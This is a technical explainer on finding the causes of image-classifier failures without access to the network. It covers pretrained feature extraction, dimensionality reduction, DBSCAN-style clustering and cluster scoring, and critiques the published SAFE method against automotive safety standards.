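# Finding the causes of image-classifier errors from outside the network: pretrained features and density-based clustering

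## The problem: many failing images, few causes, and no access to the network

Black-box root-cause analysis is a way to find the kinds of images a neural network fails on, using only the images and the network's outputs. An engineer collects the test images the network got wrong and passes them through a different network, already trained on ordinary photographs, which turns each image into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm groups images with similar numbers, and a person looks at each group to see what its images share. Much of this research comes from the University of Luxembourg and its industrial partner IEE, which supplies sensing systems for cars.

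A head-pose network is a typical case. It receives a picture from a camera inside a car and assigns the driver's head to one of nine positions, such as straight, turned left or reclined. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, trained this network on 16,013 simulated images and tested it on 2,825 more, of which it misclassified 1,580. That is an accuracy of 44.07%. (Their worked example prints 88.03%, which is the accuracy of a different network in the same paper.)

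Someone now has to work out when this network fails. Comparing 1,580 pictures by eye is slow and error-prone, and the errors probably have far fewer causes than that. Attaoui and colleagues' black-box method, SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), sorted the pictures into 20 clusters. In some clusters, the head had turned so far that one eye was out of view. Others contained poses close to a borderline, for which the training set lacked examples.

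### Failures, and two meanings of "root cause"

A failure is a wrong output from the network under test, and a failure-inducing image is an input image that leads to one. Some of the papers call these images "error-inducing" instead. A classifier fails when the predicted class does not match the true class. For a network that outputs positions or angles, a failure is an error above a chosen threshold. In testing a network that locates 27 landmarks on a face, Attaoui and colleagues counted a failure when the predicted points were on average more than four pixels from the true ones, a limit that IEE's engineers suggested.

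Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) had to make similar choices in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. They count an image as a failure for a car-position network if the network places even one car more than ten pixels from its true position. For a steering network they set the limit at 0.18 radian, or 10.3 degrees, although they also describe the quantity as a squared error, which does not fit a limit in degrees. The number of failing images therefore depends partly on the limits researchers choose.

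In this literature, "root cause" usually means a characteristic that failing images share, such as a hidden eye, poor light or a bag lying in a child seat. An engineer would ordinarily use the term for a defect, such as a gap in the training data, a missing output class, an unsuitable architecture or a bug in the code. Attaoui and colleagues use the first sense when they state the aim of their comparison as finding root causes "in terms of characteristics of the input images leading to failures". A failure scenario is a distinct situation in which the network tends to fail, described by one such characteristic. A root-cause cluster is a group of failing images, produced by clustering, that presumably share a root cause. This is only a presumption because the algorithm works on failing images alone, and a feature common to them may be just as common among images that the network classifies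 correctly.

These methods show what failing images have in common, but a person still has to find the defect. In the SAFE paper, for example, a gaze network sorts the direction of a person's gaze into eight classes, running from top left to bottom right, and one cluster of its failures contains eyes that look at the middle centre. The images share that gaze direction, and the defect is that the list of classes doesn't include it. Adding more such images to the training set under the same eight labels would hardly fix this.

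Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE cannot automatically determine the underlying defect. They advise engineers to inspect the clusters for major pitfalls such as a missing class, then retrain, and to change the network if accuracy does not improve enough. They expect the clusters to help with any fault that affects the output, even a missing layer. That may be true, but a missing layer would show up in a cluster only as some visible property of the images it causes the network to misclassify.

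### Working without access

A white-box method uses the internals of the network under test: its weights, its activations (the values that its neurons compute for a given image) or its gradients (how the output would shift with small changes inside the network). A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs. White-box tools often produce heatmaps, matrices that score how much each pixel or neuron contributed to an output. A heatmap can help explain one wrong answer, but an engineer with 1,580 wrong answers would have 1,580 heatmaps to inspect. HUDD, the white-box predecessor of SAFE, deals with this by clustering the heatmaps.

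Computing those heatmaps requires extending the network's own implementation with formulas that differ between layer types. Often nobody on the safety team can do this. Attaoui and colleagues point out that companies buy finished networks they cannot modify, that they often outsource development, and that their engineers may lack the skill to alter a network. The researchers had milder versions of this problem in their own experiments. IEE supplied the face-landmark network together with its failing images, so they could not repeat its training as they did for other networks. For the 2023 comparison, they could not publish IEE's rear-seat network, so they retrained one with the same architecture but three output classes instead of the original seven.

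The black-box approach needs much less: a set of test images, the correct label for each, and the network's outputs. The outputs serve just to identify the failing images, which are then grouped using only the features that another, pretrained network extracts from them. Two images can therefore end up in the same cluster because they look similar, even if the network under test failed on them in different ways.

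The other network is a convolutional neural network, a long-established design for processing images. Its convolutional layers slide small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image, and each filter responds strongly to a particular pattern. Pooling layers shrink the resulting maps of responses, and fully connected layers at the end compute the network's output from them. During training, the layers near the input come to respond to edges, shapes and textures, which occur in almost any image, while the deeper layers come to respond to patterns more specific to the training images.

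ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million annotated images, and an ImageNet-pretrained network has already been trained on it. The network's final output sorts images into categories such as animals and household objects, which doesn't help with sorting head poses. Engineers therefore discard that output and keep the numbers from a layer shortly before it, which form the image's feature vector. VGG-16, the pretrained network in SAFE, produces 512 numbers per image, and ResNet-50, another common network, produces 2,048. This approach assumes that general visual patterns learned from photographs will also separate a face with a hidden eye from a face in shadow.

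Clustering divides a set of points into groups so that points within a group lie close together and different groups lie far apart. Here each point is the feature vector of one failing image. The main reason for using clustering is that it needs no labels. A supervised method would need examples already marked with their causes, and engineers cannot predict every cause. SAFE uses density-based clustering, which treats a crowded region of points as a cluster and leaves isolated points unassigned.

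### Why an accuracy figure does not satisfy the safety standards

Two standards govern most of this work in the car industry. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous without malfunctioning. A network that misjudges a head because one eye is hidden has no broken part, so its errors fall mostly under ISO 21448. That standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives as example causes a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly and its lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and adds that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO calls these shortcomings functional insufficiencies. One clause covers identifying them and the conditions that trigger them, and the next covers modifications that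 address the risk. The 2022 standard replaced a 2019 specification, ISO/PAS 21448, the version the clustering papers cite. ISO marked the 2022 text for revision in October 2025.

According to *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023), the two standards require engineers to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe, find countermeasures, and demonstrate that unsafe conditions are unlikely to occur. Traditional safety analysis does this by inspecting code. That doesn't work for a neural network, because its decisions come from long chains of arithmetic rather than readable instructions. ISO/PAS 21448 permits an accuracy target, but engineers remain liable for hazardous scenarios missing from the test set. Accuracy also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The gaze network is right on 95.95% of its test images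 and fails on 5,371, and the percentage would be the same if all of those failures involved a driver looking down.

Once engineers know the failure scenarios, they can judge how often each will occur, how much harm it could do and what to do about it. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a network that checks whether car seats are occupied and misclassifies child seats with a bag in them. Such bags may be very common, but the error causes a false alarm rather than a hazard. Misreading a driver's gaze is worse, because the system may miss that the driver is not watching the road. To fix the child-seat error, Attaoui and colleagues suggest retraining on more images of seats with objects in them or, if that does not work, adding another sensor such as radar. *HUDD* (2022), a paper on the white-box tool, links this kind of retraining to the emphasis in ISO/PAS 21448 on reducing the unsafe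 portion of the input space.

Clustering covers only part of what the standards require. A situation missing from the test set produces no failing images and therefore no cluster, so the liability that Fahmy describes remains. The methods also work on a network tested in isolation, and a failure there may not become a hazard once the network is part of a vehicle.

A newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI systems in road vehicles. It adds a causal model for reasoning about errors in such systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, guidance on data sets, and a safety analysis that focuses on insufficiencies. Part of that analysis covers test results, and clusters of failing test images would fit naturally there. The document leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis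 to the older standards. ISO notes that it does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, so it should not be read as requiring clustering.

The 2024 document also has a heading for "root cause classes", where the two meanings of the term can be confused. Its causal model concerns the sources of insufficiencies in the AI system, which seem closer to defects than to properties of the images. An engineer who copied "hidden eye" into that part of a safety argument would probably need to explain it further. The wording may change, since ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

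### The methods and the networks that tested them

The line of work began with *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), which introduced HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of deep neural networks, or DNNs). SAFE followed in 2022 as a black-box substitute that uses pretrained features instead of heatmaps. In 2023 the SAFE researchers published a comparison of 99 pipelines, each combining a feature extraction method, a dimensionality reduction method and a clustering algorithm, and revised it in 2024. Fahmy worked on all three papers, and his thesis brings them together with a fourth method, SEDE, which uses a simulator to turn clusters into written rules. The same group built both the white-box and black-box methods and ran the comparisons between them, so it was well placed to configure both properly, but its comparisons are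 not independent replication.

Nine networks appear repeatedly in these experiments. The figures for the first six come from the SAFE paper, and those for the last three come from the comparison of pipelines.

| Network | Task | Source of images | Accuracy | Failing images / test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | Gaze direction, eight classes | UnityEyes simulator | 95.95% | 5,371 / 132,630 |
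| OC | Eyes open or closed | UnityEyes simulator | 88.03% | 506 / 4,232 |
| HPD | Head pose, nine classes | Blender simulator | 44.07% | 1,580 / 2,825 |
| FLD | Position of 27 face landmarks | Blender simulator | 44.99% | 1,554 / 2,825 |
| OD | Eyeglasses worn or not | CelebA photographs | 84.12% | 838 / 5,276 |
| TS | Traffic-sign recognition | TrafficSigns photographs | 81.65% | 2,317 / 12,631 |
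| SVIRO | Rear-seat occupancy, three classes | SVIRO synthetic images (Blender) | 74% | 884 / 3,427 |
| SAP | Steering angle | Autopilot road images | 84% | 7,169 / 45,406 |
| CPD | Position of other cars | Apollo road images | 91% | 444 / 4,996 |

Five of the nine use simulated images because a simulator such as UnityEyes draws each picture from known settings for head angle, eyelid opening, light and so on. Researchers can then check whether the images in a cluster share a setting. Photographs don't come with these settings recorded. But simulated faces are tidier than real ones, and agreement with simulator settings does not guarantee that a cluster of real photographs will be as easy to interpret.

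The counts in the table also vary between training runs. When Attaoui and colleagues trained the head-pose network ten times, each on a different data split, the number of failing images ranged from 1,371 to 2,089. The head-pose and face-landmark networks fail on more than half of their test images. A well-trained network in a finished product would give a clustering algorithm far fewer failures to work with from the same number of test images.

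## From failing images to clusters, step by step

SAFE turns failing images into clusters in four stages. It resizes each image to suit a pretrained network, extracts a feature vector, shortens that vector, and groups the shortened vectors by density. The choices at each stage affect the resulting clusters. The published descriptions of SAFE contain a few mistakes, and an engineer who followed them exactly would get an error message at one point and meaningless scores at another.

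### Collecting the failures

Failing images should come from data that the network did not train on. A deep network usually fits its training images almost perfectly, so its few mistakes there are a poor guide to how it will do on new ones, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. The engineer keeps the test images that the network misclassifies or whose error is above the chosen limit.

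A limit of this kind throws information away, because a landmark error of five pixels then counts the same as one of fifty. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the size of each error. Their method gives every validation image a weight w between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here lᵢ is the network's loss on image i, a number that grows with the error, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets how much closeness counts relative to loss. The method therefore favours groups of neighbouring images with high loss. It finds one group at a time, and the engineer must set the group's maximum size in advance.

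Some of the collected images may be there because of a wrong label rather than a network error. For example, the person who labelled the test set may have marked a half-closed eye as open when the network classified it as closed. Images mislabelled in the same way can form a distinct cluster. Simulated images mostly avoid this problem because the simulator supplies the label.

Another option is to cluster all the test images, including those the network classified correctly, and compare its accuracy between clusters. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues did this in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, with a network that recognises 93 dog breeds and is right 90% of the time. One of their nine clusters held blurred, low-resolution pictures with cluttered backgrounds, and the network got 71% of those right. That cluster contained only 14 images, though, so the finding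 rests on four errors. Clustering everything shows at once whether a characteristic is more common among failures than among successes, but successes make up most of the points, and a rare kind of failure may disappear among them.

### Resizing the images

VGG-16 normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, and the images in the SAFE experiments are larger. Attaoui and colleagues write that they reduced images from 640 × 480 to 224 × 224 with the reshape function of NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers. This cannot work, because reshape arranges the numbers in an array into new rows and columns without changing how many there are. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a 640 × 480 image has 921,600 numbers and a 224 × 224 image has 150,528. NumPy would stop with an error. Attaoui and colleagues also state in a footnote that the new shape must hold the same total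 number of elements.

The step needs resampling, which computes each pixel of the small image from the pixels in the corresponding area of the large one. *SAFE* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), a short paper on the finished tool, says that the tool "downsamples" the images and lists among its libraries Pillow, a Python imaging library whose resize function resamples. So the mistake is probably only in the description, and the published clusters probably come from properly resized images.

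NumPy also has a function called resize, which is a worse trap because it raises no error. When the new array is smaller, the function keeps the first numbers and drops the rest. On a 640 × 480 picture, it would keep roughly the top 78 of the 480 rows and cut them into rows of the wrong length. The pretrained network would still produce a feature vector from the result, but clusters based on such vectors would be meaningless.

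Resizing a 640 × 480 picture to a square squeezes it sideways. This does little harm if every picture has the same proportions, but in a mixed set it can create clusters that differ only in how much the images were stretched. The engineer should also adjust the pixel values to suit the chosen network. For VGG-16 in Keras, the library that the SAFE tool uses, this means subtracting the average ImageNet colour from every pixel. Other networks need different adjustments.

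### From one image to 512 numbers

Suppose one of the 1,580 misclassified head-pose images enters VGG-16 as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first two convolutional layers turn it into 64 maps of the same size, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two square, reducing the maps to 112 × 112. Four more rounds of convolution and pooling produce 128 maps of 56 × 56, then 256 of 28 × 28, 512 of 14 × 14, and finally 512 of 7 × 7.

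Those last maps hold 25,088 numbers. Averaging each map over its 49 positions leaves 512, one for each pattern, which is the usual way to get a 512-number vector out of VGG-16. A high value means that the pattern is strongly present somewhere in the picture, but the average no longer shows where.

Attaoui and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. Their general formula flattens the last pooling layer into N × N numbers, which would be 49 for VGG-16. Their worked example takes 512 numbers from the "second-last fully connected layer", but the two fully connected layers before VGG-16's output produce 4,096 numbers each. Their later tool paper starts from 4,096. The original experiments may have averaged the final maps, while the later tool reads a fully connected layer, but neither paper makes this clear. Anyone repeating the work should state which layer they used, because the fully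 connected layers keep some information about position and are more closely tied to ImageNet's categories.

SAFE uses VGG-16 because its vectors are the shortest of those considered and because VGG-19, with three more layers, takes longer to run. VGG networks stack small filters. Three layers of three-by-three filters cover the same area as one layer of seven-by-seven filters but need only 27 weights, instead of 49, for each pair of input and output maps.

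### Other pretrained networks, autoencoders and fine-tuning

The later comparison of 99 pipelines also tried three networks with longer vectors.

| Network | Numbers per image | Usual input size | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 512 | 224 × 224 | A plain stack of small filters |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 224 × 224 | Shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to its output |
| Inception-V3 | 2,048 | 299 × 299 | Filters of several sizes work side by side |
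| Xception | 2,048 | 299 × 299 | Each map is filtered separately before the maps are mixed |

A longer vector can record more distinctions between images, but it can also contain more numbers unrelated to the failures, such as responses to hair or upholstery. These numbers also affect the distance between two images.

An autoencoder is another way to get a feature vector. It consists of two networks trained together, one that compresses an image into a short code and one that tries to rebuild the image from that code. The code is the feature vector. Training needs no labels and uses images from the domain itself, so the features don't depend on how much a car interior resembles ImageNet. However, training rewards accurate pixels, and a small detail such as a hidden pupil covers few of them, so the autoencoder may use most of its code for background and lighting.

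Fine-tuning trains the pretrained network further on images from the new domain. The engineer replaces the output layer, which has one output per ImageNet category, with a new one that has an output for each class in the new task, such as the nine head poses. Usually the engineer first freezes the weights of the existing layers and trains only the new layer on labelled images. The engineer then unfreezes the last few convolutional layers and continues training with very small weight adjustments, so that the network does not lose the general patterns it learned from photographs. After training, the engineer discards the new output layer and reads feature vectors from the layer before it.

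This is still a black-box method, because the fine-tuned network is the feature extractor, not the network under test. Fine-tuning does require labelled images from the domain, which SAFE otherwise needs only to identify the failures. It may also separate failures that share a cause. A network trained to distinguish nine head poses will group images of the same pose together, whatever made them fail, so if a hidden eye causes errors in two poses, those errors may end up in two clusters.

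### Newer encoders

All four networks in the table date from 2014 to 2016. Researchers now often use larger encoders (networks that turn images into vectors), and *DINOv3* (2025) distinguishes two main families. Self-supervised encoders, such as Meta's DINO series, train on images alone, for example by learning to give similar vectors to different crops of the same picture. CLIP-style encoders train on images paired with text and learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

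Alblas and colleagues come closest to directly testing a CLIP-style encoder on classifier errors. They disturbed each of their 887 dog pictures in one of five ways: artificial snow, artificial rain, motion blur, a blacked-out slice, or black bars. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%. Their method then found three clusters. One contained snow and rain, another contained blur and the blacked-out slice, and the third contained almost only the bars. So the encoder detected even mild disturbances but did not separate all five kinds. The test was also easy because every picture had a disturbance, which is rarely true of real failures.

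Alblas and colleagues use a step that SAFE lacks. The vector of a dog picture mostly reflects the breed, so they compute the average vector for each breed and subtract it from the vector of every picture of that breed. What remains should describe the surroundings. Pictures of the same breed formed clear groups in the feature space before the subtraction, but after it the breeds were thoroughly mixed. An engineer could do the same with failing images, since their true classes are known. For a head-pose network, however, the subtraction would also remove useful information, because the class is the pose, and pose is often part of the reason for the failure.

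Evidence on DINO comes from other tasks. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compares encoders at detecting defects in industrial products after seeing one normal example. DINOv2 scored 95.2% at telling defective items from normal ones, and CLIP scored far below the DINO series. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tests how well feature vectors predict the effect of removing a group of training images from an image generator. DINOv2 vectors did slightly better than CLIP vectors, even when the groups were formed using CLIP. The paper attributes this to DINOv2 capturing more geometric and lower-level features, while CLIP mainly captures meaning. If that holds for failing images, DINO would suit causes such as an awkward head angle, and CLIP would suit causes that are easy to put into words, such as sunglasses.

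A newer encoder is not necessarily better. *CANDOR* (2026) measures how far an image's nearest neighbours in feature space disagree with it, mostly on medical images, and finds no association between this measure and release year across ten encoders. On glaucoma images, the general-purpose encoders scored between 0.49 and 0.55 (lower is better), worse than the 0.46 scored by an untrained network with random weights. On pictures of aircraft, training made a very large difference. The result depends on whether training prepared the encoder for the distinctions that matter, and it may or may not have done so for images from a car-cabin camera.

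None of these studies ranks DINO, CLIP and VGG features by how well they group a classifier's failures. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that its method for finding groups of errors performs similarly with two encoders, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but both are older convolutional networks. *CAFD* (2026), a paper on fault detection with vision-language models, still uses VGG-16 to group failing inputs. A quick check is to pick a few failing images that clearly share a characteristic and look at their nearest neighbours under each encoder. If the neighbours do not share that characteristic, no clustering algorithm will recover it from that encoder's features.

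### Reducing the number of dimensions

Each image's vector of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. With that many dimensions, the distances between points tend to become similar, which makes it hard to tell crowded regions from empty ones. Many of the numbers also rise and fall together, so they repeat the same information. Dimensionality reduction replaces each vector with a shorter one before clustering.

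Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the images differ most. It subtracts the average vector from every image and computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of features varies together. The eigenvectors of that matrix are the principal components, and the eigenvalue λ of each component is the variance along it. Keeping the first k components means describing each image by its position along k directions. The share of the variance that survives is

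(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₘ)

where m is the original number of features. Because PCA only rotates the space and drops the directions with the least spread, it largely preserves the straight-line distances between images. It may still drop something useful. A rare failure scenario contributes little to the total variance, so the direction that distinguishes it can be among those discarded.

Attaoui and colleagues keep 256 PCA components, which gave the best clusters when they tried the powers of two from 2 to 256. Since 256 was the largest value they tried, the best number could be higher, or reduction might not have helped their clusters at all. They had also compared PCA with other reduction methods, and UMAP gave clusters of comparable quality but took much longer.

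The later comparison of pipelines keeps only 10 components for PCA and 2 dimensions for UMAP. Ten components can lose much of the variance. Alblas and colleagues needed 140 components to retain 90% of the variance in their dog pictures, 99 for a mixture of three sets of military vehicles, and 30 for frames from just three videos. These figures come from a CLIP-style encoder and would differ for VGG-16, but they suggest that the right number depends heavily on how varied the images are.

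UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) preserves neighbourhoods instead of distances. It first finds the k nearest neighbours of each image, often 15, and gives the link from image i to neighbour j the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its closest neighbour. The algorithm chooses σᵢ separately for each image so that the weights of its links add up to a fixed total. UMAP then places all the images in a space of few dimensions and moves them around step by step. Strongly linked images attract each other and unlinked ones repel each other until the layout settles.

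UMAP removes differences in density because it scales distances separately for each image. If the images in one region lie twice as far apart as those in another, their ρ and σ are also twice as large, so the weights are the same and UMAP packs both regions about equally tightly. But DBSCAN uses density to tell clusters from noise, so a few scattered images that failed for unrelated reasons can end up close together and look like a root-cause cluster. UMAP can also split one continuous group into several pieces.

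Yu and colleagues plotted face photographs from CelebA with UMAP and PCA, and saw much clearer clusters with UMAP. They take this as a sign that neighbourhoods capture similarity better than straight-line distance does. The plots are weak evidence, because UMAP tends to draw clear clumps whether or not the data contain them. Their second test is more convincing. They narrowed the photographs in steps from the whole set to groups such as blond men, and counted how many nearest-neighbour links fell inside each group relative to its size. This measure of coherence rose at every step, as it should, but the variance within the group, which depends on straight-line distance, did not always fall.

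UMAP followed by DBSCAN on pretrained features was the best combination in the comparison of pipelines, so the loss of density need not ruin the result. Because of that loss, however, an engineer should not trust a cluster just because it looks compact in the plot. Running UMAP again with a different random seed and number of neighbours shows which clusters persist. Checking that a cluster's members are close together in the original features also helps.

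### Grouping by density with DBSCAN

DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) needs two settings. The radius ε determines how close two points must be to count as neighbours, and MinPts is the number of neighbours that makes a region dense. In most software a point counts among its own neighbours. Each point then falls into one of three categories:

- A core point has at least MinPts points within distance ε.
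- A border point has fewer, but lies within ε of a core point.
- A noise point is neither.

The SAFE paper twice describes ε as the diameter of a dense region, but its definition of a core point uses ε as the radius, as the standard algorithm does. Reading ε as a diameter would halve the distance within which points count as neighbors.

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick a point that the algorithm has not yet visited and find all points within ε of it.
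2. If there are fewer than MinPts, mark the point as noise for now and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise start a new cluster with this core point and add all its neighbours to the cluster, including any that were provisionally noise.
4. For each added point that is itself a core point, add its neighbours too, and continue until the cluster stops growing.
5. Return to step 1 until no unvisited points remain.

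Because a cluster grows from neighbour to neighbour, it can take any shape. For example, if a head turns a little further in each of a series of failing images, the first and last images may look quite different, but DBSCAN can put the whole series in one cluster because small steps connect them. The engineer does not have to choose the number of clusters. The order in which DBSCAN visits the points affects the result only when a border point is within reach of two clusters. That point normally joins the cluster that reaches it first.

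In *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited*, Schubert, Sander and colleagues, a group that includes DBSCAN's inventors, defend the algorithm and argue that criticism of its speed should be aimed at the index structures people use to look up neighbours. Speed hardly matters for failing images, because comparing every pair among 1,580 images takes about 1.25 million distance calculations, which a laptop does in moments.

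### A worked example

Nine points in a plane can represent nine failing images after reduction to two dimensions. Five are close together near the origin, three are together in the far corner, and one is between the groups. With ε = 1.1, points one unit apart are neighbours, but points diagonal to each other, about 1.41 units apart, are not.

| Point | Points within 1.1, including itself | With MinPts = 3 | With MinPts = 4 |
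|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 3 | core | noise |
| (0,1) | 3 | core | border |
| (1,0) | 3 | core | border |
| (1,1) | 4 | core | core |
| (2,1) | 2 | border | border |
| (8,8) | 3 | core | noise |
| (8,9) | 2 | border | noise |
| (9,8) | 2 | border | noise |
| (5,4) | 1 | noise | noise |

With MinPts = 3, DBSCAN finds a cluster of five points and a cluster of three, and leaves (5,4) as noise. With MinPts = 4, the only remaining core point is (1,1), and its cluster shrinks to four points. The point (0,0) drops out because it is 1.41 away from (1,1). The three points in the other cluster all become noise, although they have not moved.

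Rare causes get lost this way. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of ten failing images in which the eye is in an unusual position. These images form a cluster if MinPts is 10 or less and become noise if it is higher. The researchers consider a value above 10 unlikely in practice, because SAFE derives MinPts from all the dense regions in the data. But this offers little protection to even rarer causes. The head-pose run used MinPts = 9, so a cause with eight images could not have formed its own cluster. In the next round of tests, the researchers planted causes on purpose and measured how often rare ones were lost. Engineers should at least look through the noise points or cluster them again with a lower MinPts.

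### Choosing ε and MinPts

SAFE sets ε first. It computes the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and plots them. Images in dense regions produce a long flat stretch, and isolated images produce a steep rise at the end. SAFE takes ε from the bend between the two, known as the knee or elbow. In the worked example, the nearest neighbour is at distance 1 for eight points and 4.24 for (5,4), so the bend comes right after 1 and 1.1 is a reasonable ε.

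SAFE's rule bases ε on the distance to each image's nearest neighbour, but with MinPts = 9 a core point needs eight other images within ε. It is more common to plot the distance to the eighth neighbour. SAFE's rule therefore tends to give a smaller ε and fewer core points, which might partly explain why only 18% to 30% of the failing images were core points in ten runs on the head-pose network. Near-duplicate images, such as successive frames of a video, make the problem worse by pushing the nearest-neighbour distances towards zero.

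The share of core points mostly reflects how ε and MinPts compare with the density of the data. Attaoui and colleagues instead interpret a higher share as a sign that the clusters have more complicated shapes and are less likely to be convex. This doesn't follow, because a dense, perfectly round cluster would consist almost entirely of core points.

With ε fixed, SAFE runs DBSCAN for several values of MinPts and keeps the result with the best silhouette. The silhouette of a point is

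s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the point sits well inside its cluster, 0 means that it lies between two, and a negative value means that it is closer to another cluster. The SAFE paper prints the denominator as max(b − a), which would give every point a score of 1 whenever a and b differ, so the scores could not tell a good result from a bad one.

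In the worked example with MinPts = 3, the point (0,0) is at distances of 1, 1, 1.41 and 2.24 from the other points in its cluster, so its mean distance to them is a ≈ 1.41. Its mean distance to the points in the cluster of three is b ≈ 11.80. Its silhouette is therefore (11.80 − 1.41) / 11.80, or about 0.88. The average over all eight clustered points is also about 0.88.

Scikit-learn, the Python library SAFE uses for clustering, labels noise points −1, and its silhouette function treats −1 as another cluster. The lone point (5,4) would then become the nearest cluster to (0,0), and the silhouette would fall to 0.78. Leaving noise out avoids this but introduces another bias, since a setting that discards every image that is hard to cluster will score well on the few that remain. With MinPts = 4, the example has no silhouette because it has only one cluster and the calculation needs another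 for comparison.

A high silhouette also doesn't mean that the clusters are useful. Alblas and colleagues got a silhouette of 0.83 on military vehicles filmed in Ukraine, better than their 0.67 on undisturbed dog pictures. But when they inspected the clusters by eye, they found that the clusters mostly reproduced which of three videos each frame came from, which the file names would have shown. They conclude that the silhouette measures only how cohesive clusters are.

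### Scores for clusters that are not round

The silhouette is also a poor fit for density-based clustering because it favours compact, round clusters. It averages the distance to every member of a cluster, and in a long or curved cluster most members are far away. For example, suppose there are two parallel rows of 21 points, with one unit between neighbours in a row and five units between the rows. DBSCAN with ε = 1.1 and MinPts = 3 puts each row in its own cluster. But for a point at the end of a row, the mean distance to the other points in its row (a) is 10.5 and the mean distance to the points in the other row (b) is about 11.7, which gives a silhouette of only 0.10. SAFE uses DBSCAN because root-cause clusters may have any shape, but it chooses MinPts using the silhouette, which penalises most shapes that aren't compact and round.

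Density-based clustering validation (DBCV) was designed for this situation. For each cluster it connects the points by the shortest possible network of links, using a distance that also grows where points are sparse. The longest link inside the network (leaving out those to its outermost points) measures how sparse the cluster gets at its thinnest place. DBCV compares this with the separation, the smallest such distance to any other cluster:

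V = (separation − sparseness) / max(separation, sparseness)

The overall score is the average of V over the clusters, weighted by each cluster's share of all the points, including noise. A result that labels half the images as noise can therefore score at most 0.5. In the example of the two rows, the score depends on the gap between the rows being wider than any gap within them, regardless of their length. DBCV still depends on the features. If it is computed after UMAP, it measures the density of UMAP's layout, including any clumps that UMAP created.

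Scores are not a substitute for inspecting the clusters. If most images are noise, ε is probably too small or MinPts too large. If one cluster contains nearly everything, ε is probably too large. In all ten runs on the eyeglasses network, SAFE found only two clusters among about 800 failing photographs. An engineer who got this result should try a smaller ε before concluding that two causes explain all of those errors, although that is possible.

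### HDBSCAN and K-means

A single ε works poorly when some failure scenarios are more varied than others. Images of closed eyes may look almost identical, while images with bad lighting differ widely. A radius that suits one group will split the other or merge scenarios that should be separate. HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version of DBSCAN, removes the need to choose one radius.

HDBSCAN first computes each point's core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance between two points with the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes points in sparse regions further away from everything else. HDBSCAN links all the points into a tree with the shortest total length and cuts the links from longest to shortest, splitting the data into smaller and smaller groups. It ignores splits that produce groups below a minimum size.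 From the remaining groups, it selects the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities, so one cluster can be much denser than another.

The engineer still has to set the minimum cluster size and the number of neighbours k, which have effects similar to those of MinPts. Alblas and colleagues reduced their vectors to 10 dimensions with UMAP, then used a minimum cluster size of 5 and a k of 25. HDBSCAN left 469 of the 887 undisturbed dog pictures, or 53%, outside every cluster. The researchers had chosen the methods and settings with the highest silhouette score, which may have favoured leaving pictures out if noise did not lower the score. They suggest trying other clustering algorithms to capture more of the data.

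In K-means, the engineer chooses the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm starts with K centres, often placed at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. This is fast and simple, but it assumes roughly round clusters. It also has no category for noise, so it puts every failing image in a cluster, even those that resemble no others.

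On the nine points of the worked example with K = 2, K-means must assign (5,4) to one of the two clusters. Both assignments are stable, so the starting centres determine which one it reaches. The assignment with the smaller total squared distance puts the point with the group of three, which moves that group's centre from about (8.33, 8.33) to (7.5, 7.25). An engineer inspecting those four images would find three that share a characteristic and one that lacks it. But K-means keeps the three together under either assignment, whereas DBSCAN with MinPts = 4 discards them.

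## Choosing a pipeline: tests with planted causes

Different pipelines sort the same failing images into different clusters, and the silhouette does not show which clusters are useful. A better test would compare the clusters with the true causes of the failures, but nobody knows the true causes of real failures. Two engineers may disagree about whether a picture is too dark, and a shadow that a person notices may have had no effect on the network. No complete list of causes exists either, so an engineer cannot tell which ones a pipeline missed.

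In their comparison of 99 pipelines, Attaoui and colleagues got around this by planting causes. They altered test images that a network had handled correctly, for example by blurring them, so that the network failed. Since the network had been right about the original image, the blur must have caused the failure.

### How the researchers planted the causes

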